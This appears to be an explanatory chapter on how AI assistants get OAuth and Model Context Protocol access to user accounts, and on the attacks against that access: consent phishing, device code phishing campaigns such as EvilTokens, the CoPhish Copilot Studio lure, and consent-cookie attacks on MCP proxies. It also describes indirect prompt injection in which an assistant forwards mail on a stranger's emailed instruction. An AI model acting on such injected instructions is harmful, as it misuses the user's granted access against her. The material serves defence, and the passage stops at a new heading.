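# Social engineering and prompt injection against AI assistants connected to tools

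## How does an AI assistant get permission to use someone's accounts?

An AI assistant connected to tools is a language model that can act on a person's accounts as well as answer questions. It may read her mail, search her files, book her meetings or change records in business software. Two kinds of attack target this access. Social engineering deceives people, in this case into granting access they would refuse if they understood the request. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may carry them out with the access it already has. Neither attack needs a stolen password because both use genuine credentials, so this section starts with how an assistant gets them.

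An AI assistant usually gets permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application instead receives an access token, which lets whoever holds it use the account within set limits, usually for a short time. Scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail, set those limits. Many assistants connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and calling outside tools, and MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month.

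### The parties

Suppose a user, Ruth, wants her assistant to answer mail and arrange meetings. She types into the AI application, which runs an MCP client, the component that handles the protocol. The MCP server offers tools, such as searching mail or creating a calendar event, and carries out the calls. The authorisation server signs Ruth in, asks for her approval and issues tokens. The mail service, which sits behind the MCP server, stores her messages and calendar. A connector is the finished link between the assistant and the service, with the permissions Ruth has granted.

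Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, the MCP client acts on Ruth's behalf and the MCP server is the resource to be protected. The same company may run both the MCP server and the authorisation server, or different companies may run them. Real deployments often have more components. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes arrangements with several clients, MCP servers and authorisation servers spread over different organisations, with databases and internal services behind them.

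Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what that party may do. Ruth authenticates herself when she signs in, and she authorises the assistant when she approves its request to read her calendar. The names of web status codes can obscure this difference. A server that receives no valid token replies with status code 401, officially named "Unauthorized", although usually the problem is that the server cannot tell who is calling. If the server accepts the token but the token's permissions are too narrow, it replies with 403, "Forbidden".

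### From the first request to the first tool call

Ruth gives her assistant the address of a mail and calendar server, and the assistant's Model Context Protocol (MCP) client sends a request without a token. The server rejects the request with a 401 error and returns the location of a metadata document, which lists at least one authorisation server. The client chooses one and downloads that server's metadata to find out where to send Ruth for approval and where to exchange codes for tokens. MCP's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard this metadata if the issuer, which is the authorisation server's identifier, differs from the identifier the client used to look it up. Without this check, a hostile site could publish metadata under a legitimate server's name.

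Next the client needs a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorisation server. There are several ways to get one, and the July 2026 revision of MCP changed their status, as explained later in this section. For now, we assume the authorisation server already has the assistant's name and its redirect URI, the address where the server will send Ruth's browser after she approves.

The client chooses which scopes to request before it opens the browser. If the 401 reply listed the scopes that the operation needs, the client should request those. Otherwise, it requests every scope on the MCP server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's operator writes it. If the operator carelessly lists too many scopes, even a client that follows the specification will request broad access.

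Ruth's browser now opens a page that belongs to the authorisation server. She signs in there, so the assistant never sees her password. She then sees the consent screen, where she approves or refuses the application's request for access. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) separates these steps, putting the sign-in prompt before the consent page, which names the application. If Ruth approves, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the redirect URI with a one-time code. The client sends this code directly to the authorisation server and receives an access token. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can use to get new access tokens without asking Ruth again.

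Ruth asks the assistant whether she is free on Thursday. The model chooses the calendar tool, and the client sends the call to the MCP server with her access token, which it must include in every request. The server checks the token and returns the day's events. If she then asks the assistant to book a lunch but her token covers only reading, the server should return a 403 error that specifies the missing scope, and the client then sends her back for another approval. This procedure, called step-up authorisation, supports least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task requires, because the assistant does not have to request every permission at the start. However, the client's new request includes all the scopes it requested before as well as the missing one, so that earlier permissions are not lost by accident. The grant therefore grows as Ruth finds new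 uses for the assistant, and the step-up procedure never reduces it.

If a separate company runs the MCP server, that server acts as an OAuth client when it connects to the mail service and needs a second token, issued by the mail service's authorisation server. It must not forward the token that Ruth's assistant sent. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. Forwarding can bypass rate limits and monitoring that depend on knowing whom a token is for. It can also cause the mail service's logs to attribute requests to the wrong party. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

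### What the safeguards prove

The one-time code travels through Ruth's browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless. For each flow, the client generates a random secret and includes only its hash, a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse, in the opening request. When the client redeems the code, it sends the secret itself, which the authorisation server hashes and compares with the original hash. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this ensures that "only the original requestor" can exchange the code for tokens, and clients must refuse to continue with any authorisation server whose metadata does not list PKCE support.

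PKCE ensures only that the program redeeming the code is the one that began the flow. If an attacker begins a flow with his own application, he holds the secret, so PKCE will let him redeem the code just as it lets Ruth's assistant do so.

Exact matching of redirect URIs guards against a different trick, in which an attacker alters the approval link to send the code to his own site. The authorisation server compares the address in the request with the addresses on record for that client ID and rejects the request unless one is identical. A match proves only that the code is going to an address the application listed, not that the application can be trusted with it.

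An assistant that connects to many authorisation servers is also exposed to mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one of the servers tries to make the client hand over a code that an honest server issued. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate noted that this kind of attack is more prevalent where a single client serves many servers, which is how MCP works. PKCE does not help because, as a fuller draft of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains, the deceived client sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. To prevent the attack, the authorisation server can include its issuer identifier when it returns the code, so that the client can compare it with the one it recorded beforehand. Since July 2026 clients must make this comparison whenever the identifier is present. However, authorisation servers only "should"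 include it, and a client may proceed if the server neither sends the identifier nor advertises that it does, so the check protects only users whose honest servers have adopted it. The specification's maintainers expect to make inclusion mandatory in a later revision.

Audience binding restricts where a token works. The client names the MCP server it will use when it asks for approval and again when it redeems the code, and the authorisation server ties the token to that MCP server. An MCP server must reject any token meant for another. Ruth's calendar token therefore won't work at her company's document store, and a dishonest calendar server can't use her token there. Some authorisation servers do not support this binding, however, and it does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was made for, where his requests look like Ruth's. For that reason, the Model Context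 Protocol rules recommend short-lived access tokens. They also require authorisation servers to replace a public client's refresh token each time the client uses it. Public clients are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as most desktop applications.

### How the authorisation server recognises the assistant

All of this assumes that the authorisation server already has a name and a redirect URI for the application. That was reasonable on the older web, where a developer who wanted to use a mail service registered with it in advance and received a client ID. With MCP, however, Ruth can paste in the address of a server even if its operators and her assistant's developer have never heard of each other. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, treat this as the typical case and point out that the server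 may not even have existed when the developer released the client.

MCP's first answer was Dynamic Client Registration. The client sends its name and redirect URI to an open address at the authorisation server and receives a new client ID on the spot. Carleton (2025), in *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*, set out the trouble with this on the Model Context Protocol blog:

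- The list of registrations grows without limit, because the same assistant on Ruth's laptop and on her desktop computer registers twice.
- An administrator who wants to know which applications have access may find hundreds of entries for a single product.
- The server has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired.
- Anyone at all can write to the server's database through the registration address, which invites denial-of-service attacks.

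Registration poses a security problem as well as an administrative one. Under Dynamic Client Registration, the client supplies its own name and redirect URI, and the authorisation server has nothing to check them against. An attacker can register an application under a well-known assistant's name, with a redirect URI the attacker controls, and the consent screen will display that name.

The replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, turns the client ID into a web address. The developer publishes a short document at that address, over an encrypted connection, listing the application's name and permitted redirect URIs. When a request arrives, the authorisation server fetches the document and checks that the client ID in it exactly matches the address and that the redirect URI in the request is on the list. The server needs no registration database, and every copy of an application shares one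 ID. An attacker cannot add his own website to the genuine assistant's list unless he takes over the site where the developer publishes it. An authorisation server can also accept client IDs only from domains it trusts.

The final text of 28 July 2026 marks Dynamic Client Registration as deprecated and directs new implementations to the metadata documents, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification had already recommended in its November 2025 revision. The older method still works with authorisation servers that support nothing newer. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says that a future version will remove it, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records a policy of at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. A client that supports every method should use an ID its developer arranged in advance if it has one, otherwise a metadata document,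 and Dynamic Client Registration only as a fallback.

Metadata documents do not prove that an application is what it claims to be. An attacker can buy a domain and publish a document there under a familiar name. The authorisation server can verify the domain, but Ruth has to notice that it is the wrong one. Desktop applications pose a harder problem. Many of them receive the one-time code at localhost, an address that means "this computer" and does not identify any particular application. A malicious program on Ruth's machine can present the genuine assistant's client ID and collect the code at localhost, and the consent screen will show the genuine assistant's name. Authorisation servers must display the host name of the redirect URI and should add a warning when it is only localhost, though it is doubtful that many users could interpret either. Carleton regarded impersonation as a separate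 problem under both methods of registration, and proposed signed statements from the developer's own servers as an additional layer of protection. The case for the July change is strong on administration and redirect URIs, but much weaker on helping a user tell whether the program asking for access is the one she thinks it is.

### Connections that follow another route

Not every connector goes through these steps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorisation optional. Servers that a client reaches over the web should follow the rules above if they support authorisation. An MCP server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges data directly with the AI application should not follow them, and should instead get its credentials from its environment, for example from a key that someone has saved in the computer's settings. There may then be no consent screen. Some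 connectors do not use MCP, because a developer can link an assistant directly to a service's programming interface, such as that of a mail service. Such a link may still use OAuth, with the same tokens and scopes, but MCP's rules on discovery and registration do not apply.

An extension to the Model Context Protocol lets an organisation set up its employees' connections centrally, so that new staff find them ready at first login. *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), from the identity software company Auth0, presents this central approval as a cure for "consent fatigue", the weariness users feel after repeated prompts. It may well be a cure, but the token then records an administrator's decision, and Ruth may not know that the assistant can read her mail until it does.

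### The confused deputy

A connection that passes every check can still go wrong, for a reason recognised long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Hardy and his colleagues gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics there on which language features customers used. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because it had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote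 the billing records.

The term "confused deputy" comes from this paper and means a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so he got the compiler to do it for him. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not reject every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Protecting the billing file by name was not enough, because other files there were also sensitive. The underlying problem, he argued, was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep the authority it got from one separate from the authority it got from the other.

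Tymshare first added a command that let a program state which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of typing its name. He could not give it one for the billing file because he would never have had one.

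An assistant's tool call separates the two things that Hardy wanted to join, the permission and the target. The access token supplies the permission. The model supplies the target, such as which message to forward and to whom, as ordinary data in the call, and it draws that data from everything in its context, including both Ruth's request and the mail it has just read for her. Better OAuth security does not change this. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a vendor's commentary on the July changes, argues that they strengthen the way a client proves itself to a server but leave the authorisation of each request outside the specification. A vendor has reason to stress such a gap, but the description fits Ruth's case. The rules require the token to be valid, meant for this server and wide enough in scope, but they include no check on who wrote the instruction behind the call.

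Even when a call's token passes all of those tests, Ruth's mail server cannot determine whether her consent was informed. The token looks the same whether she read the consent screen carefully, approved it in a hurry, or an attacker got her to approve his own application (consent phishing). The server also cannot determine whether the current instruction is hers. A call that forwards a contract to an outside address carries the same token whether Ruth asked for it or the assistant found the request in a stranger's email (indirect prompt injection).

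## How are people tricked into approving an attacker's access?

An attacker can get a token for someone's account by tricking the owner into approving it. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, then tricks the victim into approving it on the provider's genuine consent screen. In device code phishing, the attacker tricks the victim into entering a short code that signs the attacker's device or application in to the victim's account. Neither method depends on AI, and the campaigns reported in 2026 targeted ordinary mail and file accounts, not AI connections in particular. But AI products give attackers new ways to make a request look genuine.

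### Approving the attacker's application

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public notice of 1 September, describes the attack in steps. The attacker creates an application, gives it a harmless-sounding name that suggests, for example, file storage or identity verification, and registers it with the provider. He chooses the permissions it will request, which may include reading and writing mail and files. He then contacts the victim under a false identity. For example, a supposed journalist might send Ruth a link and ask her to review a draft article.

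The link takes the victim to the provider's real sign-in page, where she signs in and then sees the consent screen. If she clicks "Allow", the provider issues tokens to the attacker's application as it would to any legitimate one. PKCE and redirect URI matching do not prevent this, because the application belongs to the attacker. He can now read her mail and send messages in her name.

The FBI has seen consent phishing since late 2025 in attacks on prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The attackers contacted them on a commercial messaging application, posing as government officials, media figures or other well-known people, and passed off the malicious link as a file-sharing service. In earlier campaigns, they posed as event planners who needed to verify a guest's identity. CyberScoop, a security news site, pointed out that the authorities did not disclose how many accounts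 the attackers had compromised. The notice is good evidence that attackers use this method on real people, but not of how often it works.

The FBI warns that a victim may change her password and think the matter is closed, but the attacker's application has its own tokens and keeps its access. To end that access, Ruth has to remove the application in her account's security settings. Even if she does so promptly, she cannot recover mail that the attacker has already copied. To prevent the attack, the FBI advises people to verify a sender's identity independently and to authorise only trusted applications. That leaves the decision with the person the attacker is deceiving, and on a personal account usually nobody else reviews it.

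### Entering the attacker's code

Device code sign-in is meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as smart TVs and printers. The TV displays a short code, and its owner opens the provider's sign-in page on a phone or laptop, types in the code and signs in. The provider then issues tokens to the TV. The device requesting access can therefore be entirely separate from the browser where the user approves it. Microsoft identifies this separation as the weakness attackers exploit in its account of a large 2026 campaign.

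An attack on Ruth's work account would go as follows:

1. Ruth receives an email about an invoice or a shared document and follows the link to a page the attacker controls.
2. The attacker's program asks Microsoft for a device code, as a TV would, and the page displays it with an explanation, for example that she must enter the code to view the file.
3. A button takes her to Microsoft's real device sign-in page. She enters the code and signs in.
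4. The attacker's program, which has been checking every few seconds whether she has finished, receives an access token and a refresh token for her account.

A device code is valid for only 15 minutes. Attackers used to put the code in the email itself, so the attack failed if the victim opened the message 20 minutes later. In the 2026 campaign that Microsoft describes, the attackers' page requested a new code when the victim arrived, and often copied it to her clipboard so that she only had to paste it.

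Ruth has one more chance to notice that something is wrong. Since 2021, Microsoft has asked users during sign-in to confirm that they are signing in to the application they expect. But someone who believes she is opening a document already has an explanation for the sign-in, so she will probably click "Continue".

### Why multi-factor authentication does not stop either attack

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. It works well against a thief who tries to sign in with a stolen password, because he does not have the phone. In consent phishing and device code phishing, however, the genuine user signs in and supplies the second proof herself. According to Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, the victim of device code phishing enters the device code, then her username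 and password, then her second factor if the account requires one, and the attacker receives the resulting token.

Sometimes the victim does not see a security prompt. According to Microsoft, a victim who is already signed in only has to paste the code and confirm. The attacker does not face a prompt later either, because he uses a token that the provider issued after a successful sign-in. Huntress says the refresh token lasts up to 90 days, and it can remain valid after a password reset.

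Stronger forms of authentication have the same limitation. A passkey works only on the website for which the user created it, so a fake sign-in page cannot capture anything useful, but in these attacks the sign-in page is real. Microsoft's guidance on the campaign still recommends multi-factor authentication and passkeys, which is sensible advice against password theft but does not address the trick with the code.

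The attack is also hard to investigate because the sign-in is genuine. In *The New Hotness in Phishing*, Taiwo and Dubree report that the only trace left for an investigator is a token issued to a session the attacker controls. They draw on their work at the security firm TrustedSec, responding to Microsoft 365 break-ins.

### The campaigns of 2026

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group active since August 2024 against governments, defence, telecommunications and other sectors, with lures that resembled WhatsApp, Signal and Microsoft Teams. Microsoft found no vulnerability in its own code behind the attacks. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Push Security that the number of device code phishing pages had grown about 37.5 times by early 2026.

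Much of the growth came from services that sold the attack ready-made. The operators of one such service, EvilTokens, first posted publicly on the messaging platform Telegram on 16 February 2026. Huntress saw the first compromises on 19 February and a steep rise from 2 March. Among the attacks it could see between 2 and 19 March, it counted 344 affected organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany, and on 23 March it attributed the attacks to EvilTokens. In an article for The Hacker News, Reco, a company that sells monitoring for this kind of access, reports more than 340 organisations within five weeks. That number appears to be Huntress's count, rounded, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

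The full number was far higher. When Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September, Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reported more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. *See No EvilTokens*, by Daniel, Johnson and colleagues (2026) at SpyCloud, reported more than 8,700 compromised accounts in the company's own data. SpyCloud helped with the disruption. With a US court's authorisation, the partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men on 11 September and later released them on bail. Greig's *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (2026) reported that Microsoft described the men as alleged operators and believed that others may have supported the service.

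Construction and trades firms were the largest group of victims that Huntress identified in March, with 26, followed by 18 law firms and 15 nonprofit and social service organisations. The most common lures were invitations to bid for construction work and documents that supposedly needed a signature. This suggests that the attackers wanted mailboxes containing invoices and payment instructions. Huntress gives no indication that they looked for accounts connected to an AI assistant.

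The attackers used AI. Huntress found no two identical lures and inferred that automation or AI had tailored them, and Microsoft reported that generative AI wrote emails to suit each victim's role. EvilTokens, which charged customers $1,500 to join and $500 for a recurring subscription, also gave them a chatbot that read the stolen mailbox. Customers could use preset prompts to find discussions of wire transfers, identify the people who moved money and get suggestions for whom to impersonate. With this chatbot, a criminal who knew nothing about Ruth's employer could understand its payment arrangements soon after she entered the code.

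A second service, Kali365, appeared in April. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), a notice of 21 May, describes a Telegram-based subscription that supplied AI-generated lures, campaign templates and a dashboard for tracking targets. In the version the FBI describes, the phishing email itself contains the device code. The FBI gave no number of victims. The Record's *FBI warns of Kali365 phishing attacks* adds that several security companies had reported hundreds of attacks through the service the month before, though this figure does not measure how many accounts the criminals took over.

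The number of services makes it difficult to tell one campaign from another. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* describes a control panel for criminals that shares infrastructure and working methods with EvilTokens. Its functions range from device code phishing to payment fraud and stealing files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) tracks another wave, which began on 13 April from servers at a different hosting company, BL Networks. Huntress recorded 113 successful logins from those servers on 20 and 21 April. The activity had declined by July, but Huntress still saw 26 critical incidents involving 23 accounts between 3 and 27 July.

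### Limiting device codes and revoking tokens

Few office workers need to sign in a TV or printer with their work account, so an organisation can block device code sign-in for most of them. In Microsoft 365 it does this through Conditional Access, a set of rules that accept or reject a sign-in according to its circumstances. Both Microsoft and the FBI recommend the block. The FBI advises administrators to find out first who legitimately needs device codes, to allow limited exceptions, and to exempt emergency accounts so that a mistake does not lock everyone out. Exempt accounts remain vulnerable to the attack.

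A rule can also fail without anyone noticing. Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping* attributes successful attacks to sign-in methods that organisations had never explicitly blocked, and to Conditional Access policies that "looked correct but weren't". An administrator therefore needs to try a device code sign-in and confirm that it fails. Organisations can also require a compliant device, meaning a computer that meets their security rules. According to Huntress, device code sign-in cannot proceed from a non-compliant device. This requirement is harder to impose where staff or contractors use their own computers.

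Blocking the attackers' servers stops the attacks only temporarily. In March, Huntress blocked logins from Railway, the legitimate hosting service behind the EvilTokens attacks, for all customers whose subscriptions and settings allowed it. By 23 March this had stopped 113 attempted compromises. The next wave came from BL Networks, which the block did not cover.

If an attack succeeds, the organisation has to revoke the victim's tokens as well as reset her password. Revocation usually cancels the refresh token, but Microsoft found that existing access tokens could keep working for up to an hour and that attackers often used that time. Microsoft recommends temporarily disabling the account, even though this interrupts the victim's work. Continuous Access Evaluation, a Microsoft feature that rechecks access while a token is in use, can shorten the delay to minutes.

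Investigators have to clean up more than tokens. In some cases the attackers registered a new device within ten minutes to get a credential that would keep them signed in for longer. In others they waited several hours and then created inbox rules that hid or redirected messages. A forwarding rule keeps sending mail to the attacker after every token has expired, so investigators have to find and delete the rules separately.

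### CoPhish: a Microsoft chatbot as the lure

People who connect AI assistants to their accounts see more consent screens. According to the article in The Hacker News, users now click through them as they once clicked through cookie notices. This is plausible, but the article includes no measurements, and its contributor sells a product meant to address the problem. There is more concrete evidence that an AI product can make a malicious request look trustworthy.

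*CoPhish* (October 2025), by the monitoring software vendor Datadog, demonstrated this with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents. Anyone with a licence or a full trial can build an agent. The agent can have a demonstration page that is on a genuine Microsoft domain and looks similar to Microsoft's own Copilot assistants. An attacker can build the agent in his own Microsoft environment and send its link to people anywhere.

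The page greets the victim and offers a "Login" button. The agent's builder decides where the button leads, and in Datadog's demonstration it led to the consent screen for a malicious application. After the victim clicks "Accept", a genuine Microsoft service shows her a numeric code, which she types into the chat to complete the sign-in. This is a normal step for Copilot Studio agents, though it may seem odd to her. The agent then receives her token.

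A builder can also edit an agent's sign-in steps. Datadog's researchers added a step that sent the token to a server they controlled. The token went directly from Microsoft's computers, so the user's web traffic showed no connection to that server. The agent could then carry on a normal conversation. An attacker could also program the agent to use the token, for example to read the victim's mail and send out what it found.

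Datadog ran this demonstration on a test account and reported no victims, so it shows that the technique worked in October 2025 but not that criminals have used it. Compared with ordinary consent phishing, the technique adds a convincing setting and a convenient way to collect the token. A user who checks the web address will find a Microsoft domain, so the usual advice about suspicious links can falsely reassure her. The consent screen works as it does in any other consent phishing attack, so a rule that prevents her from approving the application will stop this version too.

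Microsoft has tightened those rules several times. In 2020 it introduced a setting that prevents users from approving external applications from publishers whose identity Microsoft has not verified. Verification makes impersonation harder, but Microsoft cannot tell from it what a publisher will do with the mail it receives. In July 2025 Microsoft also began requiring, by default, an administrator's approval before an application could read or change all the files and SharePoint sites a user can access.

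Datadog found two ways around these protections. The first was to use an internal application, meaning one registered inside the victim's own organisation. Under the July default, users could still let such an application read, write and send email and chats, and change calendars and notes. By default, any member of an organisation could register one, so an attacker who had taken over one employee's account could create an application and trick that employee's colleagues into approving it. In the demonstration, the stolen token gave access to the test user's mail and notes. Microsoft announced another change for late October 2025 that, according to Datadog, would close this gap except for notes in OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Organisations can also stop ordinary users from registering applications.

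The second way was to target an administrator, which required no foothold in the organisation. People with roles such as Application Administrator can approve any permission that an application requests on their behalf, even for an unverified external application, and the policy for ordinary users does not apply to them. In Datadog's test, the administrator could approve every category of permission without a further warning. Requiring administrator approval protects Ruth by moving the decision to someone else, who becomes a more valuable target. Even a diligent administrator has to judge the application on much the same evidence Ruth would have seen, namely its name, publisher and requested permissions. Datadog advises making sure that people in these roles know the policy will not block their approvals.

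Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get through. Microsoft's audit logs record when a user consents to an application, and Datadog recommends watching for unfamiliar applications, high-risk permissions, new agents and changes to agents' sign-in steps. But some of the logs have been unreliable. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August 2025 four kinds of administrative change to an agent, including changes to its authentication settings, left no record. Microsoft fixed this by early October, but in later tests two of the four, again including authentication changes, were not logged consistently. Datadog said the problem persisted in March 2026, while Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce it. If the attacker built the agent in his own environment, logs of agent changes would not help Ruth's employer, which would have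 to rely on the record of her consent.

### A genuine assistant's name on the attacker's request

In Datadog's demonstration, the consent screen belonged to an application the victim had never used. An attacker who can run a program on Ruth's computer, perhaps one hidden in a download or a software package, may be able to show her a consent screen with the name of an assistant she uses every day. The trick relies on localhost, the address where many desktop applications receive the one-time code.

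The malicious program opens Ruth's browser with a request that contains the real assistant's client ID, which is public. The program waits at localhost for the authorisation code. Localhost is among the addresses that the real developer listed, so the authorisation server displays the real assistant's name. Ruth recognises the name and approves, and her browser sends the code to the malicious program.

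The Model Context Protocol specification describes this risk but reports no incidents. It requires the consent screen to show the host name, which can expose an attacker who sends the code to his own website, because an unfamiliar domain will appear beside the familiar name. Neither the host name nor the recommended localhost warning helps much against an attacker's program on Ruth's computer, because she would also see both when connecting the genuine desktop assistant. Her best clue is the timing, so she should refuse a request that appears when she has not just asked her assistant to connect to something. Carleton's proposal for signed statements from the developer would address the problem more directly by giving the server evidence that the request came from the genuine program.

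The attacker first needs a program on Ruth's computer, and that program may already be able to read her files or steal saved credentials. By impersonating her assistant, he can also reach online accounts that she has never connected to it, and the tokens may keep working after she removes the program. Requiring an administrator's approval offers little protection, because the request uses the client ID of a product that the administrator may already have approved. Ruth can revoke the access in her account settings, but she may not think to do so, because it is listed under her own assistant's name.

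## How can one link or a forged click use connections the victim has already approved?

Consent phishing and device code phishing both depend on the victim approving something new. Once Ruth has connected an assistant to her accounts, an attacker may be able to use those connections without showing her another consent screen. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws that allow this in MCP servers, ChatGPT and Anthropic's browser extension. Most of the attacks required her to click one link, and in one case another program in her browser could forge the click.

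The attacks that use a link are forms of cross-site request forgery, which is much older than AI assistants. When Ruth signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in her browser. The browser sends the cookie back with later requests so that she does not have to sign in each time. If she opens an attacker's link or page, it can make her browser send the site a request she did not intend. The browser attaches the cookie as usual, so the site treats the request as hers.

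### One client ID for every assistant

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification assumes that an MCP server relies on an authorisation server that can recognise each assistant separately, but many companies did not have one. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorisation servers for *When MCP Meets OAuth* and found that only 27, about 4%, supported Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an unfamiliar assistant register itself. Obsidian attributes the low number to caution about the abuse that open registration invites.

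Many operators therefore built their MCP server as a proxy, a go-between that passes requests to an existing service. Suppose Ruth connects her assistant to her employer's accounting service through such a proxy. In its dealings with the assistant, the proxy acts as an authorisation server. In its dealings with the accounting service, it is an ordinary OAuth client with a single client ID, which its operator registered in advance and which it uses for every assistant. The first connection goes like this:

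1. The assistant registers with the proxy and receives a client ID of its own.
2. Ruth's browser opens the proxy's authorisation page, and the proxy sends it on to the accounting service with the shared client ID.
3. Ruth signs in to the accounting service and approves the request. The service may set a cookie recording that she has approved this client ID.
4. The accounting service sends her browser back to the proxy with a one-time code, which the proxy exchanges for a token.
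5. The proxy sends a code of its own to the assistant's redirect URI, and the assistant exchanges it for a second token, which works only at the proxy.

The cookie saves Ruth from approving the same application twice. This is reasonable for most applications because each has its own client ID. But a proxy can use the same client ID for any assistant, so the accounting service cannot distinguish between them.

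An attacker can exploit this by registering his own program with the proxy and giving a redirect URI on his own website. He sends Ruth a link that starts an authorisation request for that program. The proxy forwards her browser to the accounting service, which finds the cookie for the shared client ID and skips the consent screen. The service returns a code to the proxy, and the proxy sends its own code to the attacker's website. He exchanges this code for a token and can use the proxy's tools with the permissions Ruth gave her assistant. As in consent phishing, PKCE and redirect URI matching do not stop him.

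The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It has authority from Ruth's earlier approval and uses it for a program she has never approved. The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists four conditions, all of which must hold for the attack to work:

- The proxy uses a fixed client ID with the other service's authorisation server.
- The proxy allows MCP clients to register dynamically, each with its own client ID.
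- The other service's authorisation server sets a consent cookie after the first authorisation.
- The proxy does not get the user's consent for each client before it sends her to that server.

The guidance begins with the proxy's own consent page, which its operator can add even if they can't change how the other service handles client IDs or cookies.

### Consent pages, browser sessions and cookies

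The guidance requires a proxy to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before forwarding the user to the other service. If the user has not approved the client, the proxy must show a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect URI. When Ruth clicks the attacker's link, she now sees a request from a program she does not know and can refuse it. Obsidian found proxies whose consent pages omitted the client's name or the redirect URI, which left users with little basis for a decision.

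Obsidian's researchers then found a way around even a well-designed consent page. The attacker starts the request in his own browser and approves his own program on the proxy's consent page. The proxy redirects him to the accounting service, but he copies that address and sends it to Ruth instead of following it. Her click takes her directly to the accounting service, so she never sees the proxy's page. The service finds her cookie, skips its own consent screen and returns a code to the proxy. The proxy has a record that someone approved the attacker's program, so it sends him a code that gives access to Ruth's account.

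The proxy could not detect that one person had started the request and another had finished it. OAuth developers have long prevented this with a random string called a state value. The proxy attaches it when sending a browser to the other service, and the service returns it unchanged. Once the user has approved the client, the proxy ties the state value to a cookie in the user's browser and accepts the returning browser only if the two match. In the attack on Ruth, her browser would return with the attacker's state value but without his cookie, so the proxy would reject it. The guidance requires each value to work only once and to expire soon, for example after ten minutes. It also forbids setting the cookie before the user approves, because that would let an attacker craft a request that bypasses the consent page.

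This protection assumes that the attacker cannot put his own cookie in Ruth's browser. The proxy does not identify Ruth, and its cookie shows only that some browser approved some client. If an attacker plants his cookie in her browser and then sends her to the address he copied, the check will pass because both the cookie and the state value are his. He may be able to plant the cookie if he controls any site under the company's domain, because browsers let one such site set cookies that they also send to the others. An outsider can sometimes gain that control by taking over a subdomain the company has abandoned, or by inserting a script through a flaw in one of the company's pages.

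Obsidian demonstrated the method on the MCP server of Wix, a website-building company. The server's cookie had several standard protections, but none that prevented another Wix address from setting it. The researchers did not find a Wix address they could take over, so they simulated a vulnerable one by changing a setting on their own computer. The demonstration therefore shows that the cookie would not withstand such a takeover, which is less serious than a working attack on Wix's customers.

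The remedy is to start the cookie's name with `__Host-`, a prefix that makes browsers refuse the cookie unless it comes from the exact host that will receive it. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires this prefix for any cookie that records consent. It also requires the cookie to identify the client that the user approved, so that approval of one assistant cannot count as approval of another. The prefix stops an attacker from using a neglected subdomain elsewhere in the company, though a flaw on the proxy's own host may still let him get around it.

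### Square's server and another without consent

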